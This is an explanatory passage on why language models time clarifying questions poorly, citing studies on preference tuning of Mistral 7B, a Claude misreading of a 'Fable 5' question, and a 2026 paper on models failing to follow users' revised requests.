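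The 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues gives more direct evidence about post-training. They trained Mistral 7B in stages and compared its grounding acts with those of human supporters. More supervised fine-tuning made no clear difference. More preference tuning made the model agree less with people about when to use each of the three grounding acts, with correlations between the amount of tuning and agreement ranging from −0.70 to −0.89. A likely reason is that 18.4% of the rejected replies in the preference data contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. People or programs that judge one reply at a time tend to favour a complete answer, even if asking a question would have led to a better answer in the next message.

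However, preference tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the model's agreement with people was already poor before that stage. Afterwards, the model used acknowledgements and clarifying questions more often, but at less suitable moments. Post-training therefore causes much of the bad timing of questions, but better preference data alone might not produce good timing.

Some failures that look like poor judgment are explained by missing information. Language Log's *Conversational common ground* (July 2026) describes a user asking Claude Sonnet 5 when Fable 5 would be available, directly below a note in the app saying that it wasn't. Claude answered about a video game called Fable. A commenter suggested that the note was only part of the app's display and never reached the model. If so, the user reasonably treated the note as common ground, but Claude couldn't have known about it.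 Claude could still have asked which Fable the user meant.

The same excuse doesn't apply when a request is spread over several messages, because the model has everything it needs by the last one. Pretraining may contribute to these failures. Authors usually delete their false starts before publishing, so they normally still stand by the earlier statements in a finished document. A model that applies this pattern to a conversation will give its own first guess too much weight. This explanation is plausible but untested, and comparing base models with assistants on the same split tasks would help test it.

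Post-training could correct the habit, whatever its origin. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that current leading models lose accuracy when users clarify, reject or revise a request. It proposes training a student model, which receives the whole dialogue, to respond like a teacher model that receives a single message containing only the requirements that still apply. This gives the student practice in working out which earlier statements no longer hold, a skill that finished documents seldom require.
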